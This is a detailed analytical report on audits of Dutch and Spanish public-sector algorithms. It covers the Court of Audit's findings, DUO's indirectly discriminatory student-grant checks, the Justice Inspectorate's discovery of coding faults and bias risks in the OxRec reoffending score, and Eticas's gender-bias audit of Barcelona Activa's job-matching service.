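The police rejected much of this. They argued that the system made no decisions about individuals, that it posed little risk, and that the Court had applied general privacy law instead of the separate law that governs police data. Ministers later added that the crime history comes mainly from reports by the public, which limits the influence of the police's own patrols. This argument is strong for burglary, which victims usually report, but weaker for drug dealing, which often has no victim to report it. The legal objection, even if correct, does not address bias. The Court, however, had found only that nobody had checked the forecasts for bias, not that they were biased. The justice inspectorate, which also inspected the probation service's reoffending score, had read the system's code in 2021 and found it clear, but reading the code does not show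 whether the data are skewed.

### What the government did with the findings

Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, called the verdict firm and promised to work on the shortcomings. She asked the ministries' information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six failing algorithms in the meantime. According to the interior ministry's formal reply, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), they said it was, and all six stayed in use.

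The operators had practical reasons for this. The Enterprise Agency had decided nearly half of 722,000 applications for COVID-19 support within a week, and ministers estimated that without the algorithm it would have needed more than 400 extra specialists in the busiest weeks. The Court also warned that switching algorithms off has drawbacks. But the people who judged the risks acceptable worked for the ministries and agencies under audit, and several used arguments the Court had already heard. The Social Insurance Bank, for instance, replied that its other checks already covered the risk of unauthorised access.

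Some agencies fixed problems quickly. The identity office carried out the missing privacy assessment and set requirements for its vendor. The police began to block certain data on arrival instead of removing them later. The migration directorate was more reluctant, and the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) called its response and that of the police particularly worrying. By October 2022 the justice ministry had promised an impact analysis of the migration algorithm. The ministry denied that the police were resisting, and pointed out that the Court had rated 23 of their measures as effective and that many of the others existed but lacked proper records. The Court later included a section on another police algorithm, iTrechter, in its report on the justice ministry for 2025.

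### Counting AI systems

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit moved from examining algorithms closely to surveying their use, asking 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used. It published the results in October as *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024). The organisations reported 433 systems. Of these, 167 were experiments and 120 were in regular use, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), and the organisations had already ended another 141. The police had the most, with 23.

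For more than half of the systems, the organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system met expectations, sometimes because they had never set a goal. Only 5% of the 433 systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms.

Organisations put most of their systems in the lowest risk class, and the Court concluded that they have an incentive to do so. The EU's AI law sets extra conditions for high-risk systems, so an organisation saves itself work by classifying its own system as low-risk. The Court did not audit the 433 systems individually and could not establish how many were in the wrong class. About two-thirds mainly served internal processes and had no direct effect on the public, which makes a low rating plausible for many of them.

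A census of AI also leaves out simpler software. At the education agency DUO, an algorithm with three hand-written criteria caused one of the most serious discrimination cases in the Netherlands in recent years. The education ministry (OCW) stressed in a letter to parliament that the algorithm was not self-learning and involved no artificial intelligence.

### How DUO chose whom to visit

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. Some claim it while still living with their parents, so DUO's inspectors visit addresses to check. From 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk score to help select students for these checks. The score was higher for vocational students than for university students, for younger students than for older ones, and for students who lived near their parents than for those who lived far away (PONT Data&Privacy, *DUO discriminated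 with risk score fraud approach*, 2024; Van Huffelen and Dijkgraaf, parliamentary answer, 2024).

DUO's staff then decided which homes to visit by looking at how far students lived from their parents and whether they lived in a student house, according to NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024). Under the old procedure, living in a student house could exempt someone from a check. For example, a nineteen-year-old vocational student who rented a room from her aunt, two kilometres from her parents, was a more likely target than a university student who shared a house with six others in a distant city.

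None of these criteria mentions origin, but students with a migration background tend to live closer to their parents, so a rule about distance affects them more. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group and the organisation cannot objectively justify the rule.

Journalists from NOS op 3, the investigative platform Investico and a higher education press agency uncovered the pattern in June 2023. They asked lawyers about students whom DUO had accused and learned that 367 of 376 (97.6%) had a migration background. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, repeats this figure in its report for DUO. The figure was alarming, but it could not show how DUO selected students. It covered only those who had found one of these lawyers, and it did not include how many students with and without a migration background DUO had checked.

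DUO first responded that its algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality. This was true, which shows the limits of an audit that only checks the inputs for forbidden variables. After the childcare benefits scandal, DUO had searched its own processes for data on origin. In October 2021 it had also asked the government's internal audit service to examine these home checks, but only for privacy. The service started a year later and delivered its report in September 2023, three months after the journalists published.

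### Measuring origin without records of it

The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, halted the algorithm and commissioned an investigation from the accountancy firm PwC. Its report, *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs*, appeared in January 2024. DUO separately engaged Algorithm Audit to measure bias in the whole process and to study it qualitatively.

PwC found that the algorithm had indirectly disadvantaged students from ethnic minorities, and that staff had added to the problem. DutchNews (2024) reported that staff carried out more checks in neighbourhoods with relatively many immigrants. Dijkgraaf concluded from PwC's work that DUO and his ministry had designed the process without proper grounds, maintained it poorly and responded too little to warning signs.

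Both teams were hampered because DUO did not record students' origin. The first investigations relied on surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Surnames are a crude measure of origin, since a student with a Surinamese father may have a Dutch name, and someone with a foreign name may come from a family that has lived in the Netherlands for generations.

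Random mistakes of this kind make a difference between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose inspectors visit 4% of students with a migration background and 1% of other students, and the groups are equally large. If classifying students by surname puts one in five in the wrong group, the measured rates become 3.4% and 1.6%, so a fourfold difference looks like a roughly twofold one.

Statistics Netherlands then supplied data on students' migration background, which Algorithm Audit used to repeat the analysis for more than 250,000 students. The results came out in May 2024. In the ministry's *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Soepboer (NSC) over de discriminerende vooringenomenheid*, civil servants told the minister that the bias appeared stronger than PwC's work had suggested and seemed to extend to the home visits.

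Even among students with a low risk score, those of non-European descent received more visits. Because the algorithm had rated these students alike, the difference probably came from choices that staff made afterwards. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this part of the discrimination. The statistics do not show why staff made those choices, but the way they picked neighbourhoods and treated student houses, as described by PwC, could explain the difference without deliberate prejudice.

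### From apology to repayment

Dijkgraaf apologised on behalf of the government on 1 March 2024, before the new data arrived, on the basis of the rough figures and PwC's findings about the process. In November 2024 the cabinet decided to reverse all the financial measures DUO had imposed on the basis of its risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, as the Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) restates. Students do not first have to prove that they were living where they said, so some who broke the rules will presumably benefit too.

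There were good reasons not to re-examine each case. According to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, inspectors had made many mistakes, and students won about one in four of the cases that reached court. Computable reports that the data protection authority also found the risk score discriminatory, and therefore unlawful, because DUO had no objective justification for its criteria.

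DUO mostly checked the students its profile singled out, so it could not tell how much misuse it was missing among other students. It could have checked a random sample of students and compared the rate of misuse in each group. After it stopped using the algorithm, DUO switched to random checks, in which every student is equally likely to get a visit. These checks also give DUO its first fair estimate of how common misuse is.

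### Why the student-grant findings had greater consequences

The Court's 2022 audit had strong institutional backing, since the Court is independent of the ministries, published its findings and could question the ministries again the following year. But the audit mostly found missing safeguards, and an organisation can respond to such findings by saying that the remaining risk is acceptable. It would have been hard for the minister to say this about DUO, where investigators could identify a group that had received more checks and students had lost money.

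A finding of indirect discrimination requires both a disadvantage to a group and the lack of a good justification for it. The figures established the disadvantage, but they might not have been enough alone, because DUO could have replied that it had good reason to check some groups more often. PwC's study of the process left little room for that defence, because it found that the agency had never properly justified or evaluated its criteria.

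Dijkgraaf stopped the algorithm as soon as the journalists published, so the auditors cannot take credit for that. Politics also mattered, since the childcare benefits scandal had brought down a government only two years earlier. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority complained that inquiries by private investigators often duplicate its own work and cause confusion about the standard to apply, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). It added that the known cases were probably only a small part of the total.

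DUO's algorithm was not among the nine that the Court audited in 2022, although it was in use at the time. That May, the Court recommended that the government continuously compare how algorithms affect different groups. DUO kept using its risk score for another thirteen months.

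## The Dutch inspection of a reoffending risk score

Journalists prompted the student-grant case, but the next one began with preliminary research by the Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), an independent supervisor within the Dutch justice ministry. From January to October 2025, the inspectorate examined the algorithms that probation workers use when they advise prosecutors and judges. It published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms") in February 2026.

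Three organisations make up the Dutch probation service. When a prosecutor asks for advice on a suspect, a probation worker interviews the suspect and people close to them, collects criminal records and completes a structured questionnaire about nine areas of life, including housing, money and addiction. The worker then fills in OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, and finally gives their own judgement of the risk. The advice may recommend, for example, compulsory treatment or a ban from a certain area. A judge can consider the advice when deciding on a prison sentence or early release.

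OxRec turns thirteen characteristics, such as age, sex, employment and drug use, into the percentage chance that someone will reoffend within one year and within two. It gives separate percentages for any offence and for violent offences. For any offence, a chance below 30% counts as low, 30% to 49% as medium and 50% or more as high. For violent offences, the limits are 10% and 30%. In 2023 and 2024 the service used the tool about 43,500 times a year.

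### What the inspectors had access to

The Inspectorate first asked the service which algorithms it used, and the service listed seven. Two match people with community service or care, and one screens for a mild intellectual disability. The Inspectorate examined the other four, which all predict reoffending: OxRec and three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. It judged them against its own published framework, which covers human control, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and governance.

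Inspectors read the scientific studies behind the tools, the service's policies and its training material. They examined the source code, its version history and the design document describing what the software should do. They also requested figures on how often staff used each tool and how often the final judgement matched its result. They interviewed directors, privacy officers, IT staff, the service's training academy staff and five probation workers, and consulted outside experts.

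The inspectors had much wider access than most external auditors get. Oxford's researchers had also published OxRec's formulas and weights, so the inspectors could compare the service's code with the original.

They did not examine whether the score had changed the advice in actual cases, or how prosecutors and judges had used that advice. They found references to OxRec in 97 published court judgments. Dutch courts publish only some of their judgments, so the total is presumably higher.

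### Three faults and no owner

The software calculates a score by adding up the weights for a person's characteristics. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. One of two formulas then converts the total into a percentage, depending on whether the person has been in detention.

The service's software swapped these two formulas, so it overstated the risk for people who had not been in detention and understated it for those who had.

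The second fault was that the software treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. On its own, this would have made their scores wrong. But because of the swap, the software applied the right formula to them, the one for detainees, so the two faults cancelled out for this group.

The third fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse. In the calculation for any offence, the published weight is 0.571, but the software contained 0.512. In this kind of model, a weight of 0.571 multiplies someone's predicted rate of reoffending by about 1.77, and 0.512 multiplies it by about 1.67. The error made drug users look slightly less risky than the developers intended.

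The version history, code and design document showed that all three faults dated from the tool's introduction in 2018. Checking the software's result for one invented person against the published formula could have exposed the swap, but the service had too few software tests to catch it. Probation workers were also unlikely to notice it, because they could not see the weights and often never learn whether the people they advise on reoffend.

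No single person or committee was responsible for the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations, and staff gave advice on maintenance only when questions came up. Nobody had arranged to check the predictions periodically against what people later did. EU data protection law requires a privacy impact assessment for profiling of this kind. The service had carried out one for its advisory work as a whole, but it did not mention algorithms.

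### Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

OxRec would still have had problems even if the code had been correct. The developers derived its weights from the records of 37,100 people who spent time in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service also applies these weights to offenders who never went to prison and to suspects who have not been convicted.

Before introducing the tool, the service asked the developers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The tool ranked them less accurately than it had ranked the Swedes, with an area under the curve of 0.68, down from 0.75. It also greatly overestimated how many would reoffend. The developers corrected the overestimate by multiplying all the predictions by a constant, but this did not improve the ranking, and the tool still uses the weights derived from Swedish data.

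The Dutch version also defines eleven of the thirteen characteristics differently. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch probation workers also count voluntary work and caring for one's children as employment, so a weight calculated from the Swedish data may not suit the people they count as employed.

The original tool used two more characteristics, migration background and severe mental illness. The service dropped migration background because using it would mean treating people differently by ethnicity, which the constitution forbids. Instead, everyone gets 30.75% of its weight, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background. The Dutch test data did not record severe mental illness, so the Dutch version treats everyone as if they had none. A probation worker who knows that a client has psychoses cannot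 enter this, so the client's score comes out lower than it should.

The Inspectorate accepts that there can be good reasons to leave a characteristic out, but it objects to how this was done. Each weight depends on the others, so developers normally recalculate all the remaining weights after removing one. The service could have had this done during the Dutch test, or later with the data it had collected since 2018.

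### What the simulation measured

To find out how much the faults mattered, the Inspectorate ran a simulation (Annex B of its report). It listed every possible combination of answers, just over 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one twice, first with the correct weights and formulas, including the Dutch correction, and then with the service's version, including the software faults and the two missing characteristics. The simulation did not cover the changed definitions or the age of the data.

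The two percentages never matched exactly. For reoffending of any kind, the service's version was too low in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. The errors for violent reoffending averaged only about one point, because the two formulas the service had swapped differ less for violent offences.

Many of these errors did not change the risk category. Someone whose score is 35% when it should be 37% is still rated medium risk. The table shows how often the category changed.

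| Category in the service's version | Any offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The report's best-known figure, 21%, is the share of combinations with a wrong category for any offence, not the share of people. Annex B describes no weighting, so every combination counts equally. An unemployed single man of 22 counts as much as a married woman with a high income who has spent two years in prison for violence, although probation workers surely meet the young man far more often. In a list like this, every yes-or-no characteristic applies to half of the entries, so half of the simulated people would have a severe mental illness, much more than in any real caseload.

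Suppose a tool has ten possible combinations and puts two in the wrong category. Its simulated error rate is 20%, but the share of real clients in the wrong category could be half or zero, depending on how many of them those two combinations describe. The simulated rate of 21% therefore doesn't show that about 9,000 of the 43,500 people a year were in the wrong category.

The direction of the errors is uncertain for the same reason. Most errors in the simulation were underestimates, but the swap overstated the risk of people who had not been in detention. If these people make up most of the service's clients, overestimates may have been more common in practice. The service could run both the faulty and the corrected code on its stored answers to find out how many clients the software faults affected.

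The 21% comes from a simulation that compared the score the service produced with the score it should have produced. The simulation contained no real people and no information about who reoffended, so the figure is not the rate of wrong predictions. The score the service should have produced would also have been wrong about many people. Its area under the curve of 0.68 means that if one person who reoffended is paired with one who did not, the person who reoffended does not have the higher score in about a third of pairs.

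The benchmark seems to include the two characteristics that the Dutch test had left out. If so, nobody had tested that version on Dutch data. The service could not lawfully have used one of them, migration background, in the original way. Some of the 21% therefore comes from omissions that the service handled badly, and the Inspectorate did not calculate how much comes from the software faults alone.

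The inspectors simulated combinations of answers, not recommendations. The Inspectorate's own press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), added to the confusion by announcing that the risk was "incorrectly assessed in approximately a quarter of the recommendations". Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* repeated the claim for a trade audience.

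The "quarter" may be a generous rounding of 21%, or it may combine the two columns of the table. The share of combinations with at least one wrong category, for any offence or for violence, must lie between 21% and 27%, and would be about 26% if the two kinds of error were unrelated. The report doesn't give this combined figure, so 21% for any offence and 6% for violence are the safer numbers to quote.

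### The warning from 2020

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec might lead to ethnic profiling. One of its inputs is a score for the person's neighbourhood. Some neighbourhoods have relatively many residents with a migration background, so the score could indirectly reveal someone's ethnicity.

The service replied that the tool included no question about ethnicity. The minister at the time told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socio-economic status. Neither reply addressed the objection, which was about indirect discrimination like that found at DUO. Over the next five years the service did nothing to measure or reduce any discrimination.

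The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since classed neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. Organisations may use them only under strict conditions, which include showing that they substantially improve the prediction. The service had defended the neighbourhood score by arguing that it changed the predicted chance of reoffending by only 0% to 2% on average. The Inspectorate points out that such a small effect makes the score harder to justify, because it can hardly improve the prediction.

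The Inspectorate concluded that the current use of OxRec is prohibited because the service had not met these conditions. The Inspectorate did not measure whether people with a migration background received higher scores, so its evidence of discrimination is weaker than the evidence in the student-grant case.

### What staff learned about the score

According to the manuals and training material, OxRec supports probation workers' judgement but does not replace it, and they may depart from its score if they give reasons.

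A training podcast, however, told staff not to disregard OxRec, because their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that staff who disagreed with the tool's category could look at the exact percentage and adjust their judgement accordingly. OxRec's area under the curve in the Dutch test was 0.68, which is closer to a coin toss (0.5) than to perfect prediction (1). Nobody had measured the accuracy of the faulty version that staff were using.

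The software also displayed the score prominently. Staff fill in OxRec at the end of their research, see the result and are immediately asked for their final judgement. The system copies the percentage and the category into the report that goes to the court. The Inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. East, the invented benefits office, worked in the same order.

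Staff received too little explanation to judge when the score was less reliable. For example, the tool ignores severe mental illness, so it can give a low score to a client with psychoses. A probation worker could correct for this, as the child-welfare call workers did for miscalculated scores, but is less likely to do so without knowing about the omission.

Some of the five probation workers said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and that it meant they had to think and justify less. In cases of doubt, it could be decisive. But some also said they still had to explain their assessment in full and could certainly depart from the score. Five interviews are too few to show how common these habits are.

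Staff could also misunderstand the tools for sexual offences. On one of them, STATIC-99R, "high" means a 19.6% or greater chance of reoffending, while on OxRec it starts at 50% for any offence. Staff see OxRec's percentages but only a category and points for the other tools, so they may assume that "high" means the same on both. The inspectors found no errors in the code of the three tools for sexual offences, but the service had no evidence that two of them worked for Dutch offenders.

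### Why 78% agreement does not measure influence

In 2023 and 2024, the probation workers' final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. For the sexual-offence tools, the figure was 82.1%. These rates do not show that staff follow the algorithm, because they could have occurred even if it had no influence.

Two offices could both log 78% agreement with OxRec even if the score influenced workers in only one of them. In the first office, workers would have chosen OxRec's category in 78 of 100 reports without seeing it, and the score never changes their decisions. In the second, they would have chosen it in only 50, and they switch to it in 28 more after seeing it. High agreement would be unsurprising even without any influence, because workers and the tool use many of the same facts, such as past offences, work and drug use.

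The score could also have influenced some of the 22% of cases without agreement. A worker who thinks the risk is high, sees "low" on the screen and settles on "medium" has moved towards the score, but the log records a disagreement.

The Inspectorate recognised that it could not establish what staff would have decided without OxRec. It cites a 2021 study by researchers at VU Amsterdam of which factors best explained the final judgement. The OxRec score and past offences had the most influence. The researchers did not consider the score decisive overall, although it was the most important factor for violent reoffending. This analysis is more informative than the agreement rate, but it has a similar problem. OxRec is partly calculated from past offences and drug use, so a worker who weighed these facts without looking at the score would still reach judgements similar to the score.

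Measuring the score's influence requires knowing what staff would decide without it. The simplest way is to have them record one judgement before they see the score and another afterwards. If 50 of 100 first judgements match OxRec and 78 of the final ones do, the score probably accounts for most of the change. But people who have already written down an answer may stick to it, so this method could understate the influence of a score that staff normally see first.

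A randomised comparison avoids this. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the software would calculate the score but hide it until the worker had given a final judgement. If that judgement matched the hidden score in 60% of cases, against 78% when workers could see it, seeing the score would have raised agreement by 18 percentage points. To find out whether the score made the judgements better, researchers would also have to follow up who reoffended, and allow for the effect of any treatment or detention that followed the advice.

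Existing records could help show whether OxRec influences staff. Someone with a 49% chance of reoffending is almost the same risk as someone with a 50% chance, but OxRec calls the first medium and the second high. If staff choose "high" much more often just above the limit than just below it, the label is influencing them. Records from autumn 2025 allow a second test, because scores for people with the same characteristics suddenly changed when the service repaired the swapped formulas. If staff's judgements shifted at the same time and in the same direction, the score is a likely cause, provided nothing else important changed that autumn.

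### Whether OxRec counts as AI in law

The score's influence also matters legally. The EU's AI Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person. The Inspectorate does not consider OxRec banned, because the probation worker's final assessment does not rest on profiling alone. It considers OxRec a high-risk AI system, which must meet strict requirements, including on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Because the tool was already in use, the service has until 2 August 2030 to meet most of them.

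The service disagreed, arguing that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. The Inspectorate rejected this argument, as do Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, an article in a Dutch law journal. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after it goes into use, so adapting is optional. Most machine-learning systems do not keep learning after their introduction either.

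They find it harder to apply the Act's other main requirement, that an AI system must infer from its input how to produce an output. The Inspectorate reasoned that OxRec does this because a computer derived its weights from records of who had reoffended, which is how supervised machine learning works. But the statistical method dates from the 1970s, and people decided beforehand which characteristics to include and how to combine them. The computer calculated only the weights. More complex systems can identify separate risk groups that nobody specified, such as young suspects with many convictions.

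Bijlsma and colleagues do not think this proves the Inspectorate wrong. Some spam filters are about as simple, and computer scientists still call them machine learning. OxRec is also meant to make predictions, which the Act names as a typical output of AI. The European Commission's guidelines support a broad reading, but they are not binding.

A broad reading of the Act could cover everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one could exclude a score that affects people's liberty, in a field the Act explicitly treats as high-risk. The article leaves this to the EU's Court of Justice and criticises the Inspectorate for sounding too certain. It also questions the Inspectorate's view that the three sexual-offence tools are not AI because people devised their rules. Those tools, too, rest on statistical research.

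Most of the inspection's findings do not depend on whether OxRec is AI. Either way, the duty to assess privacy risks and the ban on discrimination apply, and the formulas were in the wrong places.

### The pause and the answers to parliament

The Inspectorate told the directors of the three organisations about its first findings in July 2025. It thought it logical to repair the faults as soon as possible, or to suspend OxRec if repairs could not be made quickly. It added that it had not studied the effects of a suspension, which the service expected to be very damaging to its work.

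The service repaired the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using the tool. The tool's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, still gave its status as "In use" when the service last changed the entry on 15 December 2025. According to the entry, there was "always meaningful human intervention". By then the Inspectorate had completed its investigation, in which it questioned whether this was the case.

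While the formulas were swapped, people detained for less than six months happened to get the right one, because the software also misclassified short detentions. If the service corrected only the swap, this group would begin to get the wrong formula. The state secretary's letter to parliament, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), mentions the repaired swap and "some adjustments" without listing them. The state secretary also promises a full check of the software before OxRec returns.

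The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the Inspectorate's report came out and about seven months after the first warning. Staff still assess the risk of reoffending with the structured questionnaire, but a colleague's review replaces the score. The tools for sexual offences remain in use. An internal note, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), confirms that the ministry aims to bring OxRec back after the improvements, because it believes that responsible use makes advice more efficient and consistent. Bringing it back to some offices before others, in random order, would be a good opportunity to measure its influence.

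Members of parliament asked why the pause had taken so long. The new state secretary, Van Bruggen, answered in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026) that the pause affected the daily work of many people and that the service had needed time to make new working arrangements. Struijs had also asked how many violent offenders the faulty algorithm had put back on the street early, and about the "quarter" of cases with a wrong estimate. Van Bruggen gave the figures 21% and 6%, but attributed them entirely to faults in the implementation.

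She also said that nobody could establish afterwards whether the faults had led to different advice, because a human judgement cannot be reconstructed. This is probably right for an individual case but too pessimistic for the whole caseload, since the service could compare judgements just above and below a category limit, or before and after the repair.

In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), another member asked whether anyone was known to have demonstrably received an unjustly harsh punishment because of an algorithm's estimate, and Van Bruggen answered no. This answer is weak reassurance, because the Inspectorate had not looked for such cases and the ministry considered it impossible to trace them.

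Coenradie worried instead that removing neighbourhood and income would make the predictions less accurate and benefit criminals. Van Bruggen agreed that ignoring such factors could make an estimate less realistic. The service will investigate both characteristics and remove them only if they lead to unjustified differences in treatment. Van Bruggen promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026, covering the Inspectorate's recommendations and the effect of any changes on public safety.

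## The audit of a public job-matching service in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the economic development agency of Barcelona City Council, uses software called TalentClue to match job seekers with employers. The outside vendor that owns TalentClue has not told the agency how the software selects and ranks candidates, whereas the Dutch inspectors could compare OxRec's code with its published formulas. In August 2026, Galdón-Clavell published an audit of the whole service, from the employer's vacancy to the hiring decision.

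She leads Eticas, the firm that carried out the audit. FINDHR, an EU research project on discrimination in hiring software, funded it. Eticas is one of the project's partners, according to CORDIS's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*. Barcelona Activa cooperated with the auditors. The funding conditions limited the audit to bias, so Eticas noted possible problems with privacy and governance but did not measure them.

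### Seven stages and few records

An employer sends the agency a vacancy, with the duties, required experience, hours and salary. The agency gives it to one analyst, who turns the requirements into keywords and filters, searches TalentClue, reads the profiles that come up and draws up a shortlist. The employer then interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

| Stage | Who decides | What is missing from the agency's records |
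|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy arrives | Employer | Any set procedure for checking it for discriminatory requirements |
| 2. Agency assigns an analyst | Agency | Any comparison of one analyst's decisions with another's |
| 3. Choice of keywords | Analyst | The keywords |
| 4. Search | TalentClue, on the analyst's settings | The filters used, and the vendor's matching rules |
| 5. Results | TalentClue | Who was left out |
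| 6. Shortlist | Analyst | The reasons for including or rejecting anyone |
| 7. Interviews and hiring | Employer | Systematic information on the outcome |

The missing keywords and matching rules matter because many Spanish job titles are gendered, such as *camarero* (waiter) and *camarera* (waitress). If TalentClue looks for exact words, an analyst who types *camarero* could miss every woman who wrote *camarera* in her profile. If it also finds similar words, the choice of form may make no difference. Barcelona Activa does not know which method TalentClue uses or how much weight it gives to each part of a profile. The vendor has not shared the results of any bias tests either, and Eticas got no more information than the agency did.

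The agency could discover some of this without the vendor's help. Its staff could search for both words and compare the results, or enter invented profiles that differ only in sex. These tests would reveal some of the effects of the matching rules, though not the rules themselves. Galdón-Clavell reports no such tests. She recommends that public bodies insist on documentation, evaluation results and data before they use a vendor's system. The EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but much of the necessary data, such as which candidates are shortlisted, comes from the operator's daily work. The vendor and the operator may each lack information that the other has unless the contract obliges them to share it.

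TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. Barcelona Activa states on *Access to job offers*, a web page for job seekers, that it does not handle vacancies with such criteria, except when a subsidy requires a certain age. Nobody can check whether analysts followed this policy, because the agency has no record of the filters they used.

### Half a million entries

Eticas analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a person considered for thirty jobs appears thirty times. The agency's employment services helped 30,675 people in 2021, according to Barcelona Activa (2022), so the data presumably include many repeat entries for the same people.

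An entry can include the candidate's sex, age, country of origin and education; the job's sector, salary band and hours; and how far the candidate got. It contains nothing about skills, qualifications or work experience, which an analyst would normally look at first, so the auditors could not compare equally qualified women and men.

Some of the published figures also conflict. Gender is missing from 24% of records, which would leave about 378,000 entries with a recorded gender, yet Galdón-Clavell counts more than 240,000 each for women and men. The 24% may refer to people instead of entries, but she does not explain the discrepancy. She also reports that analysts discarded 35.4% of men and 36.9% of women, although the highest rate for any age group was about 13%.

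The results on country of origin have a similar problem. Analysts shortlisted Spanish candidates in 10.27% of cases, candidates from other EU countries in 5.80% and those from outside the EU in 6.48%. The non-EU group is listed as 242 people, of whom the agency reportedly forwarded 0.077% to employers. One person out of 242 would be 0.41%, so at least one of these numbers must describe something else. Galdón-Clavell treats the findings on origin as indicative only, partly because she had no information on language skills or on whether employers recognised foreign qualifications.

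Repeated entries make the statistical tests overstate the evidence, because the tests treat each entry as a separate person. The main gaps between women and men would probably remain significant after a correction, since both groups are so large. The result for non-binary candidates is much less certain. Analysts shortlisted them in ten of 285 entries (3.51%), compared with 11.89% for men, and those 285 entries could belong to a few dozen people. The agency forwarded none of the 285 to an employer, but even at the Spanish candidates' forwarding rate of 0.518%, this would happen by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

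### Shortlists and hires

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93, above the usual warning level of 0.8.

The shortlists were less equal. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted women in 7.43% of entries and men in 9.45%, an impact ratio of 0.786 (7.43 ÷ 9.45). The ratio would have reached 0.8 if the rate for women had been 7.56%.

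| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The best-paid jobs pass the 0.8 test, but women were still clearly less likely to be shortlisted for them. EU and Spanish law set no equivalent numerical threshold, so it matters little that 0.786 falls below 0.8 and 0.829 above it.

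The gap between women and men was widest among people aged 46 to 55, where analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. Galdón-Clavell gives the ratio of the women's rate to the men's as 0.77, although these rounded rates give 0.78.

One of the largest gaps appears only in the results by sector. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. This implies an impact ratio of about 0.46. Women's share also fell significantly in three other sectors, rose in healthcare and did not change significantly in the remaining fifteen.

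Some inequality arose before the shortlist. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, against €17,639 for men, and women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors. The comparison within sectors does not control for working hours, so part-time jobs may explain some of this difference.

The near parity among people hired is reassuring only if the hiring records are reliable, but Barcelona Activa did not systematically collect outcomes from employers. If companies that hired women were more likely to report back, the final figures would look more equal than actual hiring was. The data also presumably contain fewer than about 3,300 hires for five years, because a difference of 1.7 percentage points would have been statistically significant with more.

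The records of the step before hiring are also puzzling. According to the audit, the agency sends the shortlist to the employer, but only about one in twenty shortlisted Spanish candidates are recorded as forwarded. Many candidates may have dropped out, or analysts may often have failed to update the records.

### Whether a model-only audit would have passed the service

Galdón-Clavell argues that a model-only audit, such as the bias audits New York City requires for hiring tools, would have compared registered candidates with hired ones and found the system fair. Her figures show that checking overall hiring rates would have missed the gaps in shortlisting. But hiring rates also depend on analysts and employers, so they don't measure TalentClue's output alone.

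A real model-only audit would compare the profiles that TalentClue returned with the suitable ones it left out. Nobody could do this with the agency's data, which do not include the people left out, so it is unknown whether TalentClue would have passed.

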